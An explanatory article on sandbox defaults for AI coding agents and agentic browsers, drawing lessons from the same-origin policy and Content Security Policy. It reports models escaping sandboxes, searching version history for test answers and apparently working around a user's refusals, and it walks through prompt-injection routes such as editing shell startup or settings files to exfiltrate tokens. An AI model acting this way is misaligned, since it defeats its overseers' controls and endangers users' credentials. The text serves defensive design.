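# Default Permissions for AI Agent Sandboxes and the Lessons of Browser Security

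## What a sandbox permits an agent to do, and why browsers are a useful comparison

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model picks an action, and a program around it carries out the action and returns the result, repeating until the task is finished. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way. To fix a bug, they read the source files, edit them, run the tests and work on whatever failed. The commands and programs that an agent starts run in a code runtime, which may be the user's own laptop or the vendor's server.

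A command on a laptop can ordinarily do whatever the laptop's owner can do, including opening the owner's files and connecting to any server. A sandbox is a boundary, enforced outside the model, that limits what code in the runtime can read, write and connect to. Its default permissions are what it allows before the user or an administrator changes any setting.

Browser makers have faced a version of this problem since 1995, when Netscape's browser began running JavaScript from web pages. A browser runs code from unfamiliar sites in the same program that holds the user's email and bank sessions. The protections browser makers built, and the ways those protections failed, are the longest record that designers of agent sandboxes can consult. How much of that record applies to agents depends on what a sandbox controls and what can go wrong inside it.

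### Network permissions and data permissions

Network permissions govern egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox. The coarsest control is a switch for the whole internet. A finer one is an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with everything else refused. A sandbox can also restrict the type of request. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers, offers both: a user can open the network to listed domains only, and can further limit the agent to the request types meant for fetching data, blocking those meant for sending it. (The second limit is leaky, since the address in a fetch request can itself carry data.)

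Protocols matter too, because a filter stops only the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic lets commands in Claude Code's sandbox reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the host name of each connection and can refuse it. Most database drivers do not use the proxy, so they cannot connect even to an allowed host. Neither can anything that does not use TCP, the protocol beneath most web traffic.

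Data permissions cover which files code can read, which it can write, and which credentials are present in the sandbox. Reading and writing need separate rules because code that can read files may find secrets, while code that can write them may change what runs later. Claude Code's sandbox, once the user turns it on, limits writing to the project folder and a few others, but by default it lets commands read nearly the whole computer, including credential files.

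Credentials are passwords, keys and access tokens. An access token is a string of characters that lets whoever holds it act on an account. Credentials are stored in files and in environment variables, which are named values that a program inherits when it starts, so hiding a file may not hide the secret. It is safest to keep credentials outside the sandbox because, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes, credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whoever or whatever is at fault. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the hosted version of Claude Code does this. Code in the sandbox holds only a substitute credential of limited scope. When the agent tries to send changes to GitHub, the site where many developers keep their code, a proxy checks the substitute and confirms, for instance, that the changes go to the one branch the user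 configured. The proxy attaches the real token, which the agent never holds, only after these checks pass.

### Three sources of risk

Anthropic groups the risks of agents by where the harm begins. The first category is user misuse, where someone directs the agent to do damage, either maliciously or carelessly, as when users have it run a destructive command they do not understand.

Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that some Claude models escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and that others searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models misread situations less often, but they are also better at finding ways around a restriction, including ways that nobody thought to forbid.

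The remaining category is outside attackers, who reach the agent through its tools, its files or the network. Some of their methods are conventional attacks on software. The new one is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. This is the indirect form of prompt injection, in which the attacker only writes something that the system will later process.

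Training and filtering make attacks less likely to succeed. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 (since superseded) succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses. These defences therefore work well against a single malicious web page but less well against an attacker who can keep trying.

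The categories also overlap. In February 2026, as an exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and asked the colleague to run it. The prompt's routine set-up steps included reading the file of cloud credentials and sending the contents to an outside address. In 25 runs of the prompt, Claude did so 24 times. The instruction came from the user, so a filter for suspicious text from strangers would not have caught it. This was one prompt inside one company, so the result does not show how often such tricks work in general. But Anthropic's conclusion does not depend on that rate. It concluded that only limits on egress and file access would have stopped the leak, because a sandbox can enforce those limits regardless of who is responsible for a request or why it was made.

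### A bug fix with an access token on the machine

An example in OpenAI's documentation shows how the two kinds of permission interact. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug reported on a public page. The report includes an instruction, disguised as a step for reproducing the bug, to run a command that sends data from the repository (the project's code and its history) to a server an attacker controls. In OpenAI's example, the command leaks only the note attached to the latest change. Suppose the machine also holds an access token for the developer's GitHub account, as many developers' machines do, and the injected instruction is to send that token.

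Without a sandbox, the agent reads the token and sends it to the attacker, who can then use it from anywhere, on every repository the token gives access to, until somebody revokes it.

If a sandbox limits file access but leaves the network open, the agent can send out anything it can read. It has to read the project's code in order to fix it, so it can send that code, along with any key that a colleague once left in a configuration file. The token is safe if it sits outside the project folder and the limits cover reading, not just writing. Anthropic illustrates the risk of an open network with the theft of SSH keys, which log their holder in to other machines. An open network also lets the agent download and run malicious software.

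The opposite arrangement, a closed network with open files, can still leak the token, even though the agent has nowhere to send it. Every time a developer opens a terminal window, the system runs a startup file from the developer's home folder. An injected instruction could have the agent add a few lines to that file. The next time the developer opens a terminal, those lines run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access and can send the token over an ordinary connection. The network rule doesn't prevent this because it covers only sandboxed code. Anthropic names two other targets that work similarly: programs in the folders where the system looks for commands, and Claude Code's own settings file, which a command could edit to widen its own access on the next run.

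This is why Anthropic has held since 2025 that a sandbox needs both file isolation and network isolation. Each prevents the other from being undone. The argument needs no experiment because every step relies on the ordinary behavior of shells and files. Anyone considering an exception, such as making a folder writable or adding a broad domain to the allowlist, can use the same reasoning to check whether the change would cancel a restriction of the other kind.

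If the sandbox limits both file and network access, and the file limits cover reading the token, the agent may still try to follow the injected instruction, but it cannot read the token or reach the attacker's server. It can still damage the project, for instance by writing a security hole into the fix, which is one reason OpenAI tells users to review the agent's output and work log. It can also send data to any destination on the allowlist.

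### How agents resemble browsers, and where they differ

Browsers and agent sandboxes both have to run strangers' material next to a user's secrets, because the material is useful. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) collects figures for the web: third parties appear on 92% of pages, the median site among the thousand most popular includes 66 of them, and about half of websites show content they did not load themselves, because third parties load further third parties. Software projects are similar. They depend on packages by people the developer has never met, those packages depend on others, and anyone may have written the bug reports and documentation. Browser makers responded by limiting what each author's code could reach, rather than by vetting every author. The most famous limit is the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one site from reading another site's data.

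That approach works because a browser can identify the type of content it is handling. According to Iqbal, what content can do in a browser depends on its type and origin, not its wording. A browser won't send a network request because of instructions in a paragraph of text, but an agent that reads the same paragraph might.

David C traces prompt injection to how language models work. A database can keep instructions and data apart, and developers who use that separation properly are safe from SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts what comes next in a sequence of text. There may never be an equivalent fix, and Iqbal quotes OpenAI conceding much the same. Browser defences that strip out executable code therefore do not transfer, because an injected instruction is plain prose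 and passes through. Defences that limit what a program can reach have a better chance, because they do not depend on reading the content correctly.

Agents also differ from web pages in the authority they have. An advertiser's script in a web page has few powers over the user's other accounts, whereas an agent that follows the advertiser's text acts with the user's powers. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without its privileges gets it to use them. *ceLLMate* (2025), a design for sandboxing agents that operate browsers, describes agents in logged-in sessions as holding "ambient authority", meaning that the user's access is available to every action the agent takes instead of being granted for a particular one. Browsers also treat a person's click as evidence of what the person wants, and require one before a page may open a pop-up window, for example. A click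 is much weaker evidence when an agent makes it.

David C relays a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the example above, an agent that had opened the public bug report would lose the use of the token and be unable to submit the fix, so applying the rule strictly could keep an agent from finishing its task. Anthropic considers it an open question whether an agent should inherit its user's permissions or have its own identity, and suspects that the answer is a blend.

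Finally, an agent can respond to a refusal by trying something else. When a browser blocks a script's request, the script can fall back only on what its author wrote in advance. An agent can use the error message to plan its next action. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on working, and the practitioner felt that it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that an agent that continues may have found a legitimate alternative, and the practitioner could not tell which had happened. This is a single recollection, but it fits what Anthropic reports of its own models. An agent may therefore find a gap in a sandbox that ordinary software would never touch, in the course of normal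 work and with no attacker involved.

### Do people change the defaults?

A sandbox's default settings matter most if users leave them unchanged. The best-documented comparison is the home router, whose settings also protect everything behind it. Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues (2025) surveyed 392 people, mostly in mainland China, for *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes*, and 60.6% said they mostly accepted the default settings. Some didn't understand the technical terms, while others thought the defaults were good enough or just wanted to get online. Ye and colleagues estimate that 91% of the routers in their survey ran on defaults.

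That last figure is probably too high. It assumes that technicians who install routers leave the settings alone, and the survey spread through the researchers' acquaintances. It also obscures how many people change particular settings. More than nine in ten of those who set up their own router changed the Wi-Fi password. Bitdefender's *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?*, which draws on 3,242 broadband users, found that a smaller share, 47%, had never changed their router's default settings, though 81% had kept the default administrator password. It is therefore too strong to say that most people never change their router's defaults, but most people leave most settings alone, which is enough to make the defaults important.

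Developers may change default settings more often than other users do. *Do users change their settings* (2011), by the software usability firm UIE, found that users rarely change settings but that programmers and designers had often changed more than 40% of them. That evidence is old and concerns ordinary desktop software, and the router survey suggests the opposite. In that survey, people with a background in information technology were two to three times as likely as others to accept the defaults at first so they could start quickly, and to plan on changing them later if necessary.

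The most direct evidence about agents comes from the survey that Salerno and colleagues ran alongside their interviews. Only 50.5% of respondents said that they constrain an agent before it starts. That is an overestimate, because it includes people who do so through "skills", which are written guidance that the model reads but nothing outside the model enforces. In the same survey, 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. Some of them may well have done so already, by leaving in place a default that lets commands read credential files.

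*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions with five commercial agents, and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. For many users, the vendor's default settings therefore determine what an agent can do. These defaults differ between vendors. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, while OpenAI's Codex, when run on the user's machine, starts with its sandbox on and network access blocked.

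## The same-origin policy and browsers with a built-in agent

### The 1995 rule and its gaps

Netscape introduced the same-origin policy in 1995. Without it, a script on any page the user opened could read the user's email in another window. The policy lets a script read data only from its own origin, which is defined by three parts of the page's address: the scheme (http or https), the host name, and the port, a number that identifies a service on the host. If an address gives no port, the browser assumes 80 for http and 443 for https. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives four examples, each compared with the address `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html`.

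| Address | Same origin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` | Yes | Only the path differs |
| `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` | No | Different scheme, and so a different port |
| `http://example.com/dir/page.html` | No | Different host name |
| `http://www.example.com:8080/dir/page.html` | No | Different port |

The browser enforces the same-origin policy by labeling each page's scripts and data with the page's origin. When a script requests data, the browser compares the two labels and refuses the request if they differ. The comparison ignores the script's purpose and the data's content, so an attacker cannot change the result with persuasive text.

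The policy has always allowed some traffic between sites. A page may display images from anywhere, embed another site's page in a frame (a window inside the page), and send a form to any address, but its scripts can't read what comes back or look inside the frame. A page may also include a script from another site, which then runs under the origin of the page that included it. A shop that loads an advertiser's script therefore gives the advertiser access to everything on the shop's page.

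A web page could attack a user by sending requests to another site, even if it couldn't read the replies. Browsers keep a site's login cookie and used to attach it to every request to that site, whichever page had caused the request. In an attack called cross-site request forgery, a malicious page could therefore make the browser submit a form to the user's bank with a valid login cookie attached. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, calls this the web's best-known case of a confused deputy, because the browser uses the user's authority to send a request that a stranger wrote.

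At first, websites defended against this attack themselves. A site would put an unpredictable value in each of its forms and reject any submission that lacked it. The same-origin policy kept other sites from reading the value, so they could not forge a valid submission. Browsers later added a cookie attribute called SameSite, which lets a site tell the browser not to send a cookie with requests that start on other sites. In 2020 Chrome began withholding cookies this way by default, except when a user follows an ordinary link. Until then, a site had no protection if its developers had never heard of the attack.

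Other changes loosened the policy. An early feature called document.domain let pages at mail.example.com and calendar.example.com read each other if both declared example.com as their domain. But any other host under example.com could make the same declaration, including one that an attacker had taken over. Cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) is safer because the party with something to lose decides what to share. The server that holds the data names the origins that may read it, and the browser refuses all others.

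### An agent as a channel between sites

The same-origin policy restrains scripts, but it does not restrain an agent that reads a page from one origin and then types into a page from another, much as a user would. Browsers have always let people copy text from one site and paste it into another, on the assumption that people who do this intend to. That assumption no longer holds when an agent does the copying, because the user may not have intended it.

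Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how seven agentic browsers handle this. They built test websites, manually gave each agent the same kinds of requests in late January and early February 2026, and recorded what it read and did. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, in which the agent operates pages itself.

| Agent | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into a page when the user asks |
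|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

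The agents that did not read frames from other origins did not read frames from the page's own origin either, which is stricter than the same-origin policy requires. Firefox was the most restrictive, giving its agent only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. At the other extreme, Claude for Chrome could run new JavaScript inside any page or frame, because Anthropic built it as a browser extension with access to every site. Both Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could read passwords that the screen showed as dots.

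An agent is most dangerous when it can both read across origins and act. Copilot read tabs from any origin, but it apparently could not send what it read to a website. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could do both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out attacks on Atlas in both directions. In one, a page stole the contents of a frame from another origin, and in the other, a frame stole the contents of the page around it. The second is the more realistic threat, because ordinary pages with advertisements in frames are very common, while sites with sensitive data usually block other sites from framing them, and browsers restrict the cookies that would log the user in inside a frame.

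Their main conclusion is that in such a browser the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Before agents, no wording on a malicious page could change the result of comparing two labels. With an agent, some wording might defeat the protection, so it now has a failure rate. Anthropic reported that single attempts against one of its models succeeded 0.1% of the time. That rate is low for prompt injection, but an agent that fails even this rarely is a poor substitute for a check that does not depend on wording.

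The experiments show less about how high that rate is. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try to write clever injections. In their basic test, the user told the agent to do what the page instructed, which makes an attacker's job easier than usual. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused, citing rules against following instructions in web content. For those three, the study shows only that an injection could have acted across origins if it had succeeded.

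Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection. According to the University of Washington, where both researchers work, Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. The report was about what happens once someone fools Atlas's model, which a browser maker would want to know however hard the model is to fool. OpenAI's reason would make sense for a report on how easy the model is to fool. The researchers advised people to avoid agentic browsers for now.

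The study also found a problem that doesn't require injection. Some agents keep a memory of earlier conversations that mixes information from different sites. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list the animals that a fictional Alice liked, collected from several pages. The researchers point out that a fake bank page could also enter this memory. An agent that recognised the page as fraudulent at the time might later lose track of where its phone number came from and give it out as the bank's.

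### Forged requests return

In browsers with a built-in agent, cross-site request forgery is a harder problem than data theft because the existing defenses do not stop it. Sites put a secret value in their forms to prove that a request came from their own page. A manipulated agent opens the real page and presses the real button, so its request includes the secret value and is accepted.

Hossen measured this with agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page, and text on that page led the agent to approve a third party's access to the user's account. In another, the user asked the agent to finish any pending setup work, and the page led it to register an address that would receive the account's future billing events. Without a defence, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 runs. It never went through when harmless text replaced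 the attack.

Even when the model was told that only the user's task could authorise such approvals, 7 of 10 attacks on the approval page succeeded with Haiku. Hossen then moved the check to the service that receives the request. Before the agent started, the service received a list of what the task authorised, such as which company could have access to which account, and it refused everything else. The agents still sent unauthorised requests, but the service rejected all 70 of them and accepted all 73 requests that the user's task had named.

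These results come from a small test server, where the experimenter supplied the list. A real service would need another source for it, and users often give vague instructions. A user who asks an agent to finish the setup has not named any address, so under this rule the agent cannot register any. That is safe, but the user will have to come back and answer a question.

In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security consultancy Trail of Bits found similar faults in several products. It does not name them because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure. In its tests, agents leaked data from services where the user was logged in, and one attack logged the user into an account that the attacker controlled. Attackers can also reach the agent through flaws in ordinary browser code. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues examined two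 open-source agentic browsers and seven Chrome extensions with built-in agents. In all nine, an attacker who had already taken over the process displaying a page could misuse the agent.

### How often private data crosses

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure the problem. In each test, the agent first does a harmless task on a page with private information, such as a bank account or an inbox. It then does another on a page from a different origin, where an attacker has planted an instruction to write the private information there. There are ten kinds of private page and five kinds of second page (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms), making 50 combinations. A run counts as a violation only if the text written to the second page exactly matches what the attacker asked for. Nearly all the pages are synthetic, so no real person's data was at risk.

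Violation rates vary widely with the pages involved and the way the injection is written. With handwritten injections, the open-source browser BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 copied data from a recruitment site to Reddit in 3% of runs. The same browser and model copied data to Google Forms in every run for nine of the ten kinds of private page. This may be because a request for information looks normal on a form, although the benchmark does not test that explanation. When another model refined the injections over repeated attempts, the 3% rate rose to 49%, and no combination of browser, model and pages had a rate below 31%. A vendor that tested only handwritten injections on the recruitment site and Reddit would have thought its browser fairly safe.

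Wang and colleagues had to test the closed products, Comet and Atlas, by hand, and ran only three tests per combination. A result of 0 out of 3 or 3 out of 3 is therefore weak evidence about any particular pair of sites. But in total, Atlas had 99 violations in 150 runs, about two-thirds, which is too many to attribute to small samples.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner also tested BrowserOS without an attacker. When the second page contained the private page in a frame, and the user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box, the agent copied private data across every time. This is less serious than it sounds, because the request practically asked for the frame's contents and, as they note, frames from other sites rarely hold secrets on today's web. When the agent visited the two pages one after the other, with no injected text, there were no violations.

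In the attacks where the agent visited one page after another, it carried private data to the second page in its history, the running record of what it has read and done. If it had started the second job with an empty history, it would have had no data from the first page to copy. But it could still have reopened the private site if the browser remained logged in, so the login would need to be limited too.

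Filtering does not appear to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors for injected text, and none had low rates of both missed detections and false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages but raised false alarms on 6–44% of the clean ones, depending on the site. BrowseSafe missed 41–64% of the contaminated pages.

### Labels that follow the data

The defence that Wang and colleagues propose, SOPGuard, rebuilds the browser's comparison of labels around the agent. It works as follows.

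1. Whenever the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with a label giving the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces new text, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items the text depends on. The new text gets the labels of all of them. If the agent averages figures from one site with figures from another, the average carries both origins. In symbols, if a text r depends on the stored items in a set J, its labels are O(r) = ⋃ O(j), taken over every j in J.
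3. Before the agent writes text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard stops and asks the user, naming the origins involved. The write goes ahead only if the user approves.

The second step is the difficult one. Browsers never needed it because a script either reads a piece of data or doesn't, whereas an agent summarises and combines what it reads. The simplest solution would be to label each new text with every origin in the agent's history. This is safe but soon produces alarms about harmless writes, because a page the agent read an hour ago would taint everything the agent writes afterwards.

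Asking the model is more precise. Wang and colleagues compared models' answers with those of human annotators, dividing the number of origins both listed by the number either listed. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 out of 1 with two to ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower.

On the benchmark, SOPGuard reduced violations to zero. It lengthened tasks by 2–6% and did not measurably change how many the agent completed. But the security depends partly on a model's judgement about its own output, and an attacker can try to manipulate that model too. Injections designed to make it assign the wrong label succeeded slightly more often than ordinary ones, but required many more attempts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone may find more effective injections.

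The figure of zero also depends on the definition of a violation, which excludes any transfer the user approves. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how often people would approve a malicious transfer. If approval requests become routine, users may stop reading them, and SOPGuard would then record mistakes it was supposed to prevent.

### Is the origin the right thing to track?

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary. Private and public material often share an origin, so an agent can leak a user's account details by copying them into a public comment on the same site, without crossing any boundary that SOPGuard monitors. The policy is also unnecessary because many legitimate tasks cross origins, such as collecting laptop specifications from several shops into an online notebook.

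They tested the first point by running SOPGuard on their own benchmark, MicroNet, which has 28 linked websites and 56 attacks. Between 53% and 73% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The test was deliberately pessimistic. Whenever a model read untrusted text, the experimenters let the attacker choose its reply. The figures therefore show how much SOPGuard stops when the model itself blocks nothing, not the success rates to expect in practice. The objection still seems right, because SOPGuard was built to stop writes across origins, and many of the things an attacker might want do not involve such a write.

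SPIDES has a site's operator label individual parts of a page, marking which parts it vouches for and who may read the rest. A shop, for example, can separate its own text from customers' reviews and saved card numbers. The program around the model then hides untrusted and private parts behind placeholders. The agent can pass a placeholder to a second model that has no tools, or it can open the placeholder and work under tighter restrictions afterwards.

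The agent may act in the user's account without the user's approval only if nothing untrusted has influenced the action. It may send data without approval only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision to send it, or if the recipient has permission to read that data. Under these rules, all the attacks failed, and the agent completed 67–86% of the ordinary tasks.

This is the strongest result of the group, but it depends on the most demanding conditions. Website operators would have to label their pages and keep the labels correct. Users would have to maintain a list of sites they trust, and the tests assume an ideal user who can always tell a harmless request from a harmful one. The agent also asked for approval more often, with 1.84 approvals per completed task compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. *ceLLMate* applies its policy to the requests a browser sends, because a click has no fixed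 meaning, and it requires comparable work from websites. Zverev and colleagues object that it does not check whether untrusted text prompted a request that its policy allows.

### Google's Agent Origin Sets

Google has taken a different approach in Chrome, one that requires nothing from websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of origins that the browser keeps for each task. The agent may read from origins on the read-only list, and may also click and type on those on the read-writable list. If a frame comes from an origin on neither list, the browser does not show it to the model, so an advertiser's injected text in that frame never reaches the model.

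A separate component, the gating function, decides which origins are relevant to the task. It does not see the content of web pages, so an attacker cannot give it instructions directly. The agent can propose a new origin, but only the gating function can add one. When the model composes a URL itself, the browser allows only known public URLs, because a made-up one could have private data hidden in it.

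The design suits the way people use agents. Someone who wants an agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and order them from a supermarket needs it to have access to those two sites but not to their bank, and the browser can enforce that limit regardless of what the model has read. However, there are several reasons to doubt the design.

Parker acknowledges that the first version of Chrome's design tracked only the read-writable list. That fits what Roesner and Kohlbrenner saw some weeks later, when Chrome with Gemini read frames from other origins. In August 2026, Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* again described Chrome as limiting an agent to the origins its task needs, but did not say whether Chrome now enforced the read-only list.

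Roesner and Kohlbrenner also find it unclear how the gating function judges relevance and how well it would withstand malicious input. For new pages, Chrome uses a variant of the model that vets the agent's actions. Keeping web content away from this model helps a good deal, but it still judges proposals from an agent that has read that content.

Even a perfect gating function would not prevent every leak, because the lists limit which origins take part in a task but do not track which data moves between them. If a task requires reading the user's email and posting in a forum, both origins belong on the lists, and an injected message could still cause the agent to post the wrong email to the forum. The lists reduce the number of origins from which an agent can steal data, but controlling what moves between the remaining origins requires labels on the data or a person's approval.

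### From web pages to code

A code runtime has no close equivalent of an origin. A single operator is responsible for a website's host name, but the files in a project folder come from different authors.

Trail of Bits proposes that an agentic browser keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the session. While the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. If the list has one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin. If it has two or more, the agent may send none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the agent. Each attached file counts as a separate origin. The rule is simple and hard to trick, but in the bug fix from the previous section, it would cut off the network as soon as the agent had opened two source files, before the agent could install a package or submit the result. Treating the whole repository as one origin would avoid this,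 but only if we trusted everything in it.

A rule that forbids mixing sources is therefore too strict to be a default for coding agents. It would block almost every programming task, because even a small fix combines private code with public documentation. The rule may be too strict for browsers as well, since 22 of the 56 ordinary tasks in MicroNet require moving data between origins. Zverev and colleagues chose those tasks to test such movement, though, so the share does not measure how people use agents.

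Separating sessions carries over better. In SOPBench, private data from one job was available to an attacker during the next because the agent kept one history for both. A coding agent that uses a single long-lived sandbox for everything has the same weakness, and its sandbox also holds files and credentials. Giving each task a new sandbox, with an empty history and only the files and credentials the task needs, removes whatever the previous task left behind. None of these studies tested this in a code runtime, so the case for it rests on how the leak worked. The case is still strong, because Anthropic's point that credentials cannot leak from a sandbox they never enter applies to any data. Separate sandboxes also have few drawbacks when tasks are unrelated, as many are.

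Separating sources within a task has greater drawbacks. One session could read the public bug report without credentials and pass a description of the bug to another session that holds the private code. The description might still contain an injected instruction, so the second session would need limits on where it can send data. Trail of Bits suggests a similar separation for browsers, with the agent's tools running apart from the user's logged-in sessions, but concedes that this removes much of the convenience people use such browsers for.

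Labels could in principle allow more freedom, but they are harder to maintain when an agent runs code. SPIDES always blocks the browser tools that run arbitrary code, because nobody can determine in advance what such code will do. A code runtime can't do the same, since its purpose is to run arbitrary code. Its labels have to be maintained in the operating system, which handles every file a program opens and every connection it makes.

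*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. It can enforce a rule like one found in a project's instructions to agents, that data from the file holding the project's keys must never reach the network. When a program reads the file, the system labels the program. The label spreads to any files the program writes and any programs it starts, and the system blocks network connections from any program with the label. It also tells the agent which rule it broke. The label still follows the data if the agent renames the file or has a script read it. The agent cannot weaken rules loaded before it starts. The system slowed agents' work by 1.9% and a heavy software compilation job by up to 8.4%.

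This works well while the data stays inside ordinary programs, but it becomes harder when the data passes through the model. A coding agent usually sends what it reads to a model on the vendor's servers, so any rule about labelled data needs an exception for that connection, and the text that comes back has no label. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains that models paraphrase and recombine what they read, which can strip the labels off, but that distrusting everything a model derives from untrusted material could prevent much of its useful work. SOPGuard handles this by asking the model, which is accurate for text on web pages, but nobody has shown that it is accurate for a program the agent wrote after reading forty files.

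For now, labels are most useful for the few kinds of data that almost never need to be sent anywhere, such as keys and customer records. An operating system can keep those off the network without interpreting what the agent is doing. Agents have to mix ordinary source code and documentation, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests relaxing the labels on these when there is proof of authorship, such as a signature on a package's documentation. A signature identifies the author but doesn't show that the text is harmless, so this helps only to the extent that the author is trustworthy.

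Some tasks do require moving data between sources, and for these CORS is a better model than the original policy. Under CORS, nothing crosses by default, and the party that owns the data decides who may read it. For an agent's sandbox, that party is the user or the user's employer, and the task often specifies the destination, such as a particular repository or ticket. The sandbox can let data go there and block it everywhere else, as Hossen's service did with approvals. When a task doesn't specify a destination, the sandbox has to ask for permission. It should ask about a particular piece of data and a particular recipient, because a general permission to use the network would recreate the problem with document.domain.

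## Content Security Policy and leaks from AI chat windows

The same-origin policy can't protect a site from a script that appears to be the site's own. Suppose a shop displays customers' reviews and fails to neutralise code that a customer typed into one. Every visitor's browser receives the code as part of the shop's page and runs it with the shop's origin. The code can then read whatever the shop's own scripts can read. Security engineers call this cross-site scripting. Content Security Policy (CSP), which first appeared experimentally in Firefox and Chromium in 2011, limits the damage when a developer makes such a mistake. The site sends the browser a list of the places its page may load content from and connect to, and the browser blocks everything else.

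AI chat products now also rely on CSP to stop a model's reply from carrying private data out of the page. CSP has failed at this several times since 2025, partly for reasons web developers already knew.

### How a policy works

The policy travels with the page, as a line in the server's response. The shop's policy might have five parts.

| Part of the policy | Effect |
|---|---|
| `default-src 'none'` | Load nothing unless another part allows it |
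| `script-src 'self'` | Run scripts only from files on the page's own origin |
| `style-src 'self' cdn.example.org` | Load style sheets from the page's own origin and one outside host |
| `img-src *.example.net` | Load images from any host under example.net |
| `connect-src 'self'` | Let scripts open connections only to the page's own origin |

Under this `script-src` rule, the browser also refuses inline scripts, which are written directly into the page instead of in a separate file. The code in the review is inline, so it doesn't run. But many sites' own inline scripts would stop working too. Their developers can add the keyword `unsafe-inline`, which allows every inline script, including an attacker's.

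CSP does nothing until a site's developers write a policy. Without one, a page may load content from anywhere.

### Why lists of trusted hosts failed

In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google measured how well real policies worked. They used the company's search index of about 106 billion pages from a billion host names, and found policies on some 1.7 million hosts. Many policies were identical (five shopping applications accounted for a million of the hosts), so they examined the 26,011 distinct ones. Of these, 94.72% gave no real protection against an injected script. The share was almost the same, 94.68%, among the 22,425 policies that were switched on and were meant to restrict scripts.

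Most of those failures are weak evidence about lists of hosts, because 87.63% of the 22,425 policies contained `unsafe-inline` with nothing to offset it. The 2,437 strict policies, which had neither that keyword nor a wildcard allowing every host, are a better test. The researchers could still bypass 51.05% of them, and 41.65% listed at least one host that was unsafe to trust.

Many of these hosts offered JSONP, an old technique for sharing data between sites, in which a server wraps the data in a script and lets the requester choose part of the script's text. An attacker could use it to make a trusted host return the attacker's code. Other hosts stored a copy of AngularJS, a popular library that carries out instructions it finds in the page, so injected text could act as a program once the library had loaded. Neither feature endangers the host that offers it, so the operators had no reason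 to remove it and might not have known that other sites' policies depended on their hosts.

Policies that listed more hosts were less safe. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length. Listing only a folder on a host did not reliably help, because browsers stop checking the folder after a redirect. These bypass rates are minimums, since the researchers searched automatically for only a few known faults.

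### Approving scripts one at a time

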